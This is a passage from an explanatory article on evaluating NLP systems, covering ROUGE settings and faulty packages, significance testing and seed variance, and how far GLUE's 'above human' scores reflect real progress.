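| the committee rejected the new budget on Tuesday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| the committee approved its new budget on Tuesday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| lawmakers passed a spending plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate differs from the reference in one word, which makes it false. It loses one match in each of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and two in ROUGE-2 ("committee approved" and "approved the"). The second candidate changes "the" to "its", which is harmless, but it gets the same scores because ROUGE gives every word equal weight, regardless of how much the word matters to the meaning.

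The third candidate is a fair paraphrase, although it leaves out the day. Like the earlier summary about smugglers, it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. Additional references would raise its score only if one of them contained some of its words.

Ganesan's version of ROUGE uses a synonym dictionary to reduce this problem. In the phone example, it counts "screen" as a match for "display". A dictionary of single words can match "passed" with "approved", but it won't easily match "spending plan" with "budget". It also doesn't lower the score of a false summary that copies most of the reference.

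### The settings

Computing a ROUGE score requires several choices besides which version of ROUGE to use. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) shows that these choices often change a score by more than the gap between leading systems, so a paper should report them. The options in parentheses below are from ROUGE-1.5.5.

**Stemming** (`-m`) removes word endings before the comparison, using a set of rules called the Porter stemmer. It is off by default. With stemming, "killed" becomes "kill", so "police kill the gunman" matches Lin's reference perfectly on every measure. "The gunman kill police" also gets a perfect ROUGE-1, but its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L stay at 1/3 and 2/4. Stemming can never lower a score, because it can create matches but not destroy them, and it leaves the number of words unchanged.

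**Stopword removal** (`-s`), also off by default, deletes common words such as "the" from both texts. It can raise or lower a score because it changes both the number of matches and the lengths of the texts. In the phone example, the concise summary's recall rises from 46.2 to 80.0, because four of the reference's five remaining words match. Its precision falls from 75.0 to 66.7.

The original list has about 600 stopwords. According to Google, these include numbers and the names of days and months, which may be unsuitable for some tasks. If the program deletes "Tuesday" and "Friday", for instance, a summary that gives the wrong day gets the same score as one that gives the right day. Google's package leaves out stopword removal because the list has no clear licence for redistribution.

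**Sentence splitting** doesn't affect ROUGE-N, but it determines which pieces of text summary-level ROUGE-L compares. In the storm example, removing the boundary between the candidate's sentences would lower the score from 88.9 to 55.6. CNN / Daily Mail references are already divided into sentences, since each bullet point counts as one. Grusky found that some packages discard these divisions and split the text again at every full stop. That would split "U.S." and merge bullet points that don't end with a full stop.

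**Truncation** keeps only the first part of a summary, measured in words (`-l`) or bytes (`-b`). Text beyond the limit is ignored, so it neither adds matches nor lowers precision. The score isn't adjusted for summaries shorter than the limit. Lin describes these options as applying to the system's summary, but Grusky reports that they shorten all texts, including the references. If so, important content near the end of a long reference is left out of the comparison. Truncation suited DUC's fixed summary lengths, but the usual F1 evaluation scores full-length summaries without it.

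**The sub-score** is the choice between recall, precision and an F-score. ROUGE-1.5.5 prints all three. Its F-score has an adjustable weight, α (`-p`):

F = 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall)

With the default α of 0.5, this is F1. Values closer to 1 give more weight to precision, and values closer to 0 give more weight to recall. Many other texts use a parameter β instead, where α = 1 / (1 + β²) and a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-1", readers have to guess whether it means precision, recall or F1. This matters on CNN / Daily Mail, where Lead-3's recall is well above its F1.

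### Typical scores on CNN / Daily Mail

The Lead-3 baseline is a useful anchor for judging a score, since it needs no training and anyone can reproduce it. Grusky computed its F1 scores with ROUGE-1.5.5 and the options `-n 2 -m`, which request ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with stemming. ROUGE-L is included automatically. He set them beside the scores that the developers of five well-known neural systems had published:

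| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 40.34 | 17.55 | 36.58 |
| T5 (2020) | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| PEGASUS (2020) | 44.17 | 21.47 | 41.11 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| BRIO (2022) | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |

If a candidate and its reference each have 50 words, a ROUGE-1 of 40.3 means they share about 20 words, many of which may be words like "the" and "of". A ROUGE-2 of 17.6 means they share about nine word pairs. ROUGE-2 is lower because a pair matches only if its two words are adjacent in both texts.

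BRIO, the best system in the table, beats Lead-3 by 7.4 points on ROUGE-1, while T5 beats it by only 3.2. These leads are approximate because the PEGASUS, SimCLS and BRIO papers used stemming and the T5 and BART papers did not.

Lead-3's score also depends on how the data was prepared. See and colleagues' figures for it differ slightly from Grusky's. Some early papers used a version of the dataset that replaces each name with an identifier such as "@entity5". On that version, one published result for Lead-3 is 39.2, 15.7 and 35.5. See and colleagues suggest that full names raise the score because a name of several words produces several matches. A system's score is therefore comparable with Lead-3's only if both were computed on the same version of the data with the same settings.

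## How to tell whether a difference between two scores is real

System A may score higher than system B because it is better, because researchers scored the two differently, or because A was lucky in its test items or its training. With ROUGE, the main danger is different scoring, because researchers run their own scoring software. GLUE's website scores all entrants the same way, so the main danger there is luck.

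### The same summaries with different ROUGE scores

CLASSY 04, the best system in the 2004 DUC evaluation, has three published ROUGE-1 recall scores: 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) attributes the differences to the settings researchers chose. A new system that scored 38.5 would therefore have beaten CLASSY 04 or lost to it, depending on which paper its developers took the older score from.

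Grusky investigated how often papers give enough detail to rule out this problem. He searched about 110,000 publications in machine learning and computational linguistics and found 2,834 whose researchers had computed ROUGE scores. He also examined the code for 831 of them. A paper counted as reproducible if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It named its ROUGE package and listed the settings.
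- It named a package that has no settings.
- Its published code included the complete ROUGE evaluation.

Only 20% of the papers passed. Just 5% listed their settings, 35% named a package, and 6% mentioned significance testing or bootstrapping. Grusky compares the 20% with a 2015 project in which 39% of psychology studies replicated. The comparison is loose because the psychologists repeated the experiments, whereas Grusky checked whether the papers included the details and did not run the code.

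To measure how much the missing details matter, Grusky scored Lead-3 on the roughly 13,000 articles in the CNN / Daily Mail development set. He began with F1 scores from ROUGE-1.5.5 in its default configuration and then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Turn on stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
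| Split sentences at every full stop | 0 | 0 | −3.44 |
| Remove sentence boundaries | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| Remove stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone changes ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap between the leading models. This matters little when both systems are scored with the same settings, because both scores move in the same direction by similar amounts, but it can distort a comparison when the settings differ. For example, BART and PEGASUS look tied on ROUGE-1 (44.16 and 44.17), but only PEGASUS's score appears to include stemming. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raises Lead-3's, BART would be about 1.7 points ahead.

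Two ROUGE scores may not be comparable even if they come from the same package. BART's developers seem to have used files2rouge when stemming was off by default. The package's maintainer turned stemming on by default in August 2020, so later versions give the same summaries higher scores.

Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) ran into the same default in *CiteBench*, a benchmark that tests whether systems can write the passages in which a scientific paper describes earlier work. When they replaced Hugging Face's ROUGE package with files2rouge, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points. They attributed this to stemming, and found further effects from stopword removal and from how the packages divide text into words. On the dataset whose creators had used files2rouge, copying the first three sentences of the input gets a ROUGE-L of 13.3, and the best model gets 16.5. Changing the package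 therefore raises the score about as much as replacing the simplest baseline with the best model.

Published scores can also be hard to reproduce even when the model is available. Aumiller, Fan and Gertz (2023), in *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, tested five German models from Hugging Face and came within 0.5 points of the published ROUGE scores for only one. After they removed flawed examples from the test data, some ROUGE-1 scores fell by more than 20 points.

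### Errors in ROUGE packages

Many researchers use a more convenient package than Lin's original Perl program, ROUGE-1.5.5. Grusky compared 17 of these packages with the original on the same Lead-3 summaries. Only one always gave the same scores, and its distributor bundles it with a faulty package of the same name. Of the papers that named their package, 76% used one with scoring errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers are affected, assuming that papers that didn't name a package used faulty ones at the same rate.

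One of these errors affects most research on image captioning. The Microsoft package usually used in that field computes ROUGE-L with β = 1.2, which favours recall, instead of the standard F1. Grusky traced this to someone confusing two ROUGE-1.5.5 options, `-p 0.5` and the ROUGE-W setting `-w 1.2`. The mistake adds 1.21 points to Lead-3's ROUGE-L because Lead-3 has higher recall than precision, but a system with higher precision than recall would lose points. ROUGE-L scores from captioning papers that share the error can still be compared with one another, but not with scores from papers that use F1.

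Another popular package treats every character as a word. Since any two English texts have many letters in common, its scores are far too high. Grusky used it to score Lead-3, which he renamed "Rogue-3", and got 73.89 on ROUGE-1. That is 26 points more than BRIO, the best neural system in his comparison.

Google's package is much closer to the original. Without stemming, its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores were correct for every summary, but with stemming, 14% of the ROUGE-1 scores and 6% of the ROUGE-2 scores were wrong. Its `rougeL` differed from the original for 97% of summaries, mainly because it is the sentence-level version. The summary-level `rougeLsum` was always correct without stemming.

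These percentages count every discrepancy, however small. The 76% figure therefore shows that faulty software is widespread, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of the papers ranked their systems wrongly.

Researchers may not know that their package is inexact. *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) describes Py-rouge as giving the same results as the Perl program, but Grusky found differences for 4% of summaries. The paper notes that studies of dialogue summarisation used three different packages, and it reports its results with two of them, which at least allows like-for-like comparisons.

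The maintainers do not appear to have corrected the common packages. In June 2026, the newest version of Google's package was still 0.1.2, the one Grusky tested, released in July 2022 according to Snyk's package listing. Hugging Face's ROUGE metric runs Google's code, as one of its developers explains in *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, so it has the same faults.

Another widely used package, `rouge`, comes from a developer known as pltrdy. Grusky found that 96% to 100% of its scores were wrong, depending on the measure. In May 2024 the version he tested was still the latest, and pltrdy, in *Releases*, described its results as "on par with official release". But in the package's instructions, pltrdy warns that results may differ slightly from the official script's.

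The safest choice is ROUGE-1.5.5. Based on Grusky's evidence, Google's package is a good substitute for English summaries if the developer turns stemming off and uses `rougeLsum`.

### The margin of error on a GLUE task

A test set is a sample of the sentences a system might be given, and the system's accuracy would be slightly different on another sample of the same kind.

Suppose a system has probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is:

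p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Accuracy is the average of n such answers. If the items are independent, its variance is p(1 − p) / n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the accuracy will be within 1.96 standard errors of p. For WNLI, with 146 items and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 146) = 0.039, so the margin is about ±8 points. Other cases are:

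| Task | Test items | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 146 | 65.0% | ±7.7 |
| WNLI | 146 | 90.4% | ±4.8 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 88.0% | ±1.5 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | ±0.1 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test items. WNLI makes up a ninth of the GLUE score, so a margin of ±4.8 on WNLI alone means about ±0.5 on the GLUE score.

The formula is an approximation, and a poor one when the test set is small and accuracy is close to 100%. It also doesn't apply to F1 or to correlations, which need the resampling methods described below.

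### Why paired tests are more sensitive

Suppose systems A and B both take the MRPC test. A gets 1,542 of the 1,725 items right (89.4%) and B gets 1,518 (88.0%):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,487 | 55 |
| **A wrong** | 31 | 152 |

With their margins of error, A's accuracy ranges from 87.9% to 90.8% and B's from 86.5% to 89.5%, so the ranges overlap. If A and B had been scored on separate test sets, the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large between two equally good systems, would be about 0.20. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

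But A and B answered the same items. On 1,639 of them, both were right or both were wrong, so those items don't favour either system. McNemar's test uses only the other 86. If the systems were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and A would win about 43. In fact A won 55 and B won 31. With b and c for these two counts, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (55 − 31)² / 86 = 6.7

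Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 6.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The paired test therefore gives good evidence that A is better, even though the error bars overlap.

Error bars calculated separately for each system are wide partly because the test set may happen to be easy or hard. When two systems are scored on the same test set, its difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The more often the systems agree, the smaller the lead a paired test can detect.

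### Are GLUE's test sets large enough?

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examines the statistical power of GLUE comparisons. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80%.

Card and colleagues collected 119 accuracy comparisons, including 57 claims of improvement, from 14 papers about systems that scored at least as high as BERT. GLUE's organisers also gave them the test answers of 10 strong models. They used this data to predict how often a new system would agree with the best existing one. From that they calculated the smallest gain that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power:

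| Task | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. A new WNLI system would have had to get almost every answer right to be distinguishable from the best existing one. Card and colleagues recommended that researchers enlarge MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

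The other tasks look better, but many of their claimed gains were measured against baselines weaker than the best system of the time. Gains over the best system would probably be smaller.

Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant if tested. These figures are approximate because Card and colleagues did not have every system's answers and had to predict how often the models agreed.

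Low power also makes significant results misleading. A true lead of 0.6 points on MRPC will usually reach statistical significance only when chance has made it look much larger, so the published gain is likely to shrink on new data.

Card and colleagues analysed each task separately. A small gain on all nine tasks could be better evidence than a gain on any one task, but they left that question for later work.

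### Testing a difference in ROUGE

McNemar's test needs answers that are either right or wrong. For ROUGE, a developer can use a paired bootstrap instead:

1. For each document, subtract system B's score from system A's.
2. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the test set, allowing the same document to come up more than once.
3. Average the differences for the documents drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times, and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

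If this range excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. ROUGE-1.5.5 has a built-in bootstrap, but it gives a range for each system's score separately, so comparing two of these ranges has the same weakness as comparing separate error bars.

Card and colleagues used a related method, the randomisation test, for the translation metric BLEU. The test swaps the two systems' outputs on a random subset of the test items, recalculates the difference in scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

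Hong and colleagues applied a third paired method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to ROUGE. They rescored 12 systems with identical settings on 50 groups of news articles from DUC 2004. The top six had ROUGE-2 recall between 9.20 and 9.78, and none of the differences between them was significant.

Only one system, RegSum, scored significantly higher than CLASSY 04 (9.75 against 8.96, p = 0.048). ICSISumm scored slightly higher than RegSum, at 9.78, but its p-value was 0.071. This can happen because the p-value depends on how consistently one system beats the other, as well as by how much. Even RegSum's result is weak evidence, since Hong and colleagues tested 28 pairs of systems on each measure. If all the systems were equally good, one or two pairs would, on average, pass at the 5% level by chance.

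CNN / Daily Mail has 11,490 test articles, so the choice of articles affects the average score much less. If the ROUGE-1 scores of individual summaries had a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on the average would be about ±0.2. Computing one system's score with stemming and the other's without would distort a comparison on this test set much more than sampling error would.

### Luck in training

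A significant result shows that one trained model probably does better than another on items like those in the test, but not that its training method is better, because the same method can produce a good model in one run and a poor one in another.

Fine-tuning BERT involves two random elements: the starting weights of the added final layer and the order of the training examples. A number called a seed determines each. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT model 2,100 times, changing only the seeds. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA they tried every combination of 25 seeds for the weights and 25 for the order, which makes 625 runs per task. On SST-2 they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. All scores are from the development sets:

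| Task | Standard deviation across runs | Earlier published BERT scores | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.3 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 |

The two kinds of seed contributed about equally to the spread. The standard deviations on the three smaller tasks were large partly because some runs failed, scoring little better than always giving the most common label.

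On MRPC, BERT's best run beat the published development scores of the newer models XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). A developer who tried hundreds of seeds for an old method could therefore make it look better than its successors. The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs Dodge and colleagues tried, so a fair comparison requires the same number of runs for both systems.

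The best score from 625 BERT runs probably overstates how good BERT can be, because part of it comes from a chance fit with the development set. RTE's development set has only 277 items, so a score of 70% accuracy has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

Averaging several runs is more reliable than taking the best one, but it can require many runs. If two systems both had RTE's standard deviation of 6.9, the difference between their averages would have a margin of error of roughly ±9 points with five runs each and ±4 points with 25. Failed runs cause much of this variation, so it helps to report how many runs failed and the average with and without them.

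### A checklist for comparing two scores

- Score both systems on the same test data with the same package and version. If that isn't possible, check that the older paper's set-up matches before copying its score.
- State all the settings. Hong and colleagues, for example, listed every option that they passed to ROUGE-1.5.5, including stemming and the 100-word limit.
- Train each system with several seeds, using the same number for both. Report the average, the spread and any failed runs.
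- Use a paired test: McNemar's for accuracy, and a paired bootstrap or randomisation test for ROUGE, F1 and correlations.

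## What it meant for a model to score above people on GLUE

In June 2019, about a year after GLUE's launch, a system outscored people on the benchmark. The human score was 87.1, and by 2022 the best system had reached 91.3. More than half of that lead came from two tasks in which people had little chance to learn the labelling rules. But systems had also become much better at GLUE's tasks, including some where the labelling rules were not a problem.

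### The scores from 2018 to 2022

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, at launch | Best baseline (multi-task, with ELMo) | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, earlier version | 83.9 |
| June 2019 | MT-DNN, ensemble | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 |
| January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 |
| | *People* | *87.1* |

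MT-DNN is Microsoft's version of BERT, fine-tuned on several tasks at once. Its June 2019 entry was an ensemble, meaning it combined the predictions of several models. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019) reports that this entry was the first system to score above people on GLUE, though the article gives the human score as 85.1.

Vega v1 comes from the online retailer JD.com and several Chinese universities. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built it and lists its rivals' scores as of 1 January 2022. In October 2022 Microsoft announced that T-ULRv6, a multilingual model with 4.6 billion parameters, had taken first place.

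### Where the 87.1 came from

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online. For each GLUE task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue, but this filter was weak because they could look at the correct answers and then change their own.

The remaining workers labelled 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI) for about $17 an hour. Five people labelled each item. Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote as the human answer, except on STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's organisers then scored these answers against the private labels.

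The 87.1 is therefore the score of a panel of five lightly trained non-experts. Voting makes such a panel more accurate than its individual members. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice people tend to miss the same items, so the benefit is smaller.

The crowdworkers' light training lowers the human score. On CoLA, the grammar task, they had a Matthews correlation of 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on 200 examples in an earlier study. Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative because people with more training would probably do better.

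The sample was also small. With 500 items and an accuracy of 93%, the margin of error is about ±2 points. The margin on the nine-task average is probably around ±1 point, nearly as large as XLNet's lead over people in July 2019.

### People against BERT

When Nangia and Bowman compared people with BERT, the gap was 6.6 points, or 6.5 before rounding. Dividing each task's gap by nine shows how much it contributed:

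| Task | People | BERT | Gap | Effect on GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | −3.8 | −0.4 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | −10.7 | −1.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | +23.5 | +2.6 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | +30.8 | +3.4 |

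WNLI and RTE account for 6.0 points of the 6.5-point gap between people and BERT. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 84.9 and BERT 84.2, so their scores were already almost equal in October 2018.

WNLI and RTE have the smallest training sets in GLUE. RTE is nearly the same task as MNLI, and people did about equally well on both, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE. The May 2019 version of MT-DNN, which could apply what it learned from MNLI's 393,000 examples, scored 85.1 on RTE. BERT seems to have done worse on RTE mainly because it had too few training examples.

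To test how much BERT depended on training data, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it again with at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task:

| Training examples | GLUE score | MNLI | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 60.5 |
| 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| *People (20 for practice)* | *87.1* | *92.4* | *70.0* | *66.4* |

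When fine-tuned on 500 examples, BERT scored lower than the best launch baseline trained on all the data. QNLI was an exception, where BERT's score fell only from 92.7 to 85.7. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this is partly because QNLI's text comes from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's pre-training data.

### Why people lost on Quora questions

Suppose one Quora user asks "How do I learn to cook?" and another asks "What is the best way to learn cooking at home?" Sensible people could disagree about whether these are duplicates. The correct answer in QQP depends on how similar its labellers thought duplicates had to be.

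Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material used to create QQP, so they tried to work out the labelling rule from the data, but they struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels. A model can learn which pairs usually count as paraphrases from 364,000 labelled pairs, while a worker with 20 practice examples mostly has to guess. The low-data experiment supports this explanation, because BERT fell below people on both paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC, when it had only 1,000 examples.

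Nangia and Bowman also compared people with BERT on only the test items where all five workers agreed. This restriction should remove items that the instructions left unclear and items that are simply hard. BERT learned the labelling rules from its training data, so it should benefit mainly from removing the hard items. On the remaining items people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 to 10.2 points. People's QQP score rose by 11.8 points and BERT's by 4.6. On MRPC, people moved from behind BERT to slightly ahead.

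This is useful evidence about unclear instructions, but 93.7 is not a better estimate of human ability. The selection favours people because it discards every item on which any worker disagreed with the others, and the panel was most likely to be wrong on those items.

### The WNLI breakthrough

Always giving the most common answer scores 65.1 on WNLI, and no system had beaten that until May 2019. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) reached 74.7 by changing both the format and the training data.

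In WNLI's format, a system has to judge whether "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large" entails "The trophy was too large." Kocijan and colleagues instead hid the word "it" and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "the trophy" and "the suitcase" in the gap, which is close to what BERT does in pre-training. They answered "entailed" if the noun in the second sentence, here "the trophy", was the most probable candidate.

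They then trained BERT on two sets of similar problems. One was an existing collection of about 1,300 pronoun puzzles, which are easier than Winograd schemas. The other had 2.4 million examples from Wikipedia. A program made these by finding sentences that use the same noun twice, hiding the second occurrence and offering other nouns from the sentence as wrong answers. In a sample of 200 of these examples, about 9% had no clear answer and the rest were split almost evenly between easy and hard.

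| Training | WNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| New format only | 65.8 |
| Wikipedia examples | 71.2 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 71.9 |
| Both | 74.7 |

Changing the format alone got one more item right than always answering "not entailed". With 146 test items, the margin of error is about ±7 points, so the differences between the last three rows are uncertain.

By July, XLNet had reached 90.4 and both MT-DNN and RoBERTa had 89.0. This second jump did not require extra training data. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports using only the pronoun examples supplied with the benchmark, and fewer than half of those, because its training method needed examples with the correct noun. A stronger pre-trained model in a suitable format could therefore produce most of the improvement.

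WNLI had a large effect on how models compared with people on GLUE. Between May and June 2019, MT-DNN's GLUE score rose by 3.7 points, of which 2.7 came from WNLI. If it had still scored 65.1 on WNLI, its overall score would have been 84.9.

### Which tasks put systems ahead

The 2.8 GLUE points that XLNet gained from the WNLI breakthrough exceed its 1.3-point lead over people. Without them it would have scored 85.6. But XLNet was still behind people on WNLI, so the task can't explain why it was ahead overall. The leads of XLNet and Vega v1 break down as follows, in GLUE points:

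| Task | XLNet, July 2019 | Vega v1, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC and QQP | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| QNLI | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| CoLA | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| STS-B | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| SST-2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| WNLI | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| RTE | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| **Lead over people** | **+1.3** | **+4.2** |

(The entries don't add up exactly because of rounding. XLNet's published results give only one metric each for MRPC and QQP, so their combined share is what remains after subtracting the other tasks.)

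XLNet's overall lead over people in 2019 came entirely from the two paraphrase tasks, where the crowdworkers' main handicap was not knowing the labelling conventions. On the other seven tasks, people were still 1.2 points ahead on average.

Leading systems had also begun to make QNLI much easier by comparing several candidate sentences for each question and accepting only the best one, as *RoBERTa* explains. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set this way, but 94.7 on the development set when it judged each question-sentence pair separately. The difference amounts to about half a point on the overall GLUE score.

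Vega v1 had a broader lead, averaging 2.0 points above people even without the paraphrase tasks, though nearly all of that margin came from CoLA and QNLI. Its CoLA score of 73.8 is also higher than the linguistics students' 71.3, but the comparison is rough because the students labelled only 200 examples.

### The case for real progress

The human baseline's weaknesses don't affect comparisons between systems, which show large gains. MNLI is a good test because people could reproduce its labels well without much training. The best baseline at GLUE's launch scored 76.8 on MNLI, BERT scored 86.3, XLNet 90.0 and Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 92.5.

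Some of the improvement came from better methods. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, trained a version of their model on the same text as BERT, with almost the same settings. It beat the best of three BERT variants on all eight GLUE tasks they reported, with gains of 7.2 points on RTE and 1.1 on MNLI.

More data and longer training also helped. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and also learns by predicting hidden words, but it trained on about ten times as much text and in much larger batches. Its accuracy on the MNLI development set was 90.2, compared with BERT's 86.6.

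These gains extended beyond GLUE. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, BERT scored 72.0, RoBERTa 83.2 and XLNet 85.4. Tuning a system to GLUE's tasks would not raise its RACE score this much. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in GLUE scores to larger models, more computing power, more data and better architectures.

A model scoring above people on GLUE is strong evidence of progress in transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task or body of text on another, but weaker evidence of human-like understanding. When XLNet passed people on the main benchmark, the best result on GLUE's diagnostic set was still about half the human result.

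### Were the systems superhuman?

Developers then claimed human-level performance on individual tasks. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced that Turing NLR v5 had reached "human parity" on MNLI and RTE, the last two tasks where people were ahead. The model scored 92.5 on MNLI and 94.1 on RTE, compared with 92.4 and 93.6 for people. Zhong and colleagues claimed that Vega v1 was the first system to beat people on SST-2, by 97.9 to 97.8, and on WNLI, by 97.9 to 95.9.

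The MNLI, RTE and SST-2 leads are well within the margin of error of the human scores. The WNLI lead is about three items. Vega v1 also had an advantage on WNLI that people did not have. Its developers had the model label the test sentences, then trained it further on its own answers and repeated the process. This training did not use the correct test labels, but it allowed the model to adapt to the test sentences before giving its final answers.

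By 2023, people were 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that rankings like this do not justify the word "superhuman". They concentrate on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but several of their objections apply to GLUE:

- **Different test items.** On RTE, people answered 500 of the 3,000 test items, while systems answered all of them. Since the 500 were chosen at random, this makes the human score less precise but does not bias it against people.
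- **Poor training and pay.** Some crowdworkers on other datasets earned only $3.60 an hour, which may have made them careless. GLUE's workers earned much more, so their lack of training is the more serious problem.
- **Doubtful labels.** One item says that few women are in parliament in most Pacific countries. The label says this entails that women are poorly represented in parliament, although the second sentence no longer mentions the Pacific. A model can learn such habits from training data, while a careful person may lose points for a defensible answer.
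- **A low standard of comparison.** Chess programs had to beat Garry Kasparov. Language systems had only to beat an estimate of what ordinary annotators would do, and the estimate varied with the procedure.
- **Right answers for the wrong reasons.** Systems may use shortcuts in the data, and they often can't give explanations that reflect how they reached an answer.

Learning a dataset's conventions can be useful. If Quora wants to merge duplicate questions according to its own rules, a model that follows those rules is better for the job than an untrained person. This is a reasonable argument for using the model, but it doesn't show that the model understands questions better than people do.

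Tedeschi and colleagues also acknowledge that their criticism does not prove that people were still better than the models. GLUE's human baseline can't show which was better, because that would require giving people proper training and testing them on the same items as the models.

### Where GLUE can still separate systems

By January 2022, GLUE barely distinguished between the systems at the top of its leaderboard, five of which scored between 91.0 and 91.3. Vega v1 was 0.1 points ahead of Turing NLR v5 only because it had about three more correct answers on WNLI. Without WNLI, Turing NLR v5 would have been first, by 90.6 to 90.4.

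GLUE is more useful for systems that must be small. Encoders such as BERT, which read text but are not designed to write it, are still common in search and data filtering because they take little compute to run. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) used GLUE to find out how best to train them.

A model with 150 million parameters scored 89.5 on GLUE when 6% of the words were hidden during pre-training and 88.3 when 30% were hidden. Search results, however, were best when half the words were hidden. Park and colleagues combined 5% and 50% in the same training run, with a separate output layer for each. The resulting model scored 89.4 on GLUE and matched the best search result.

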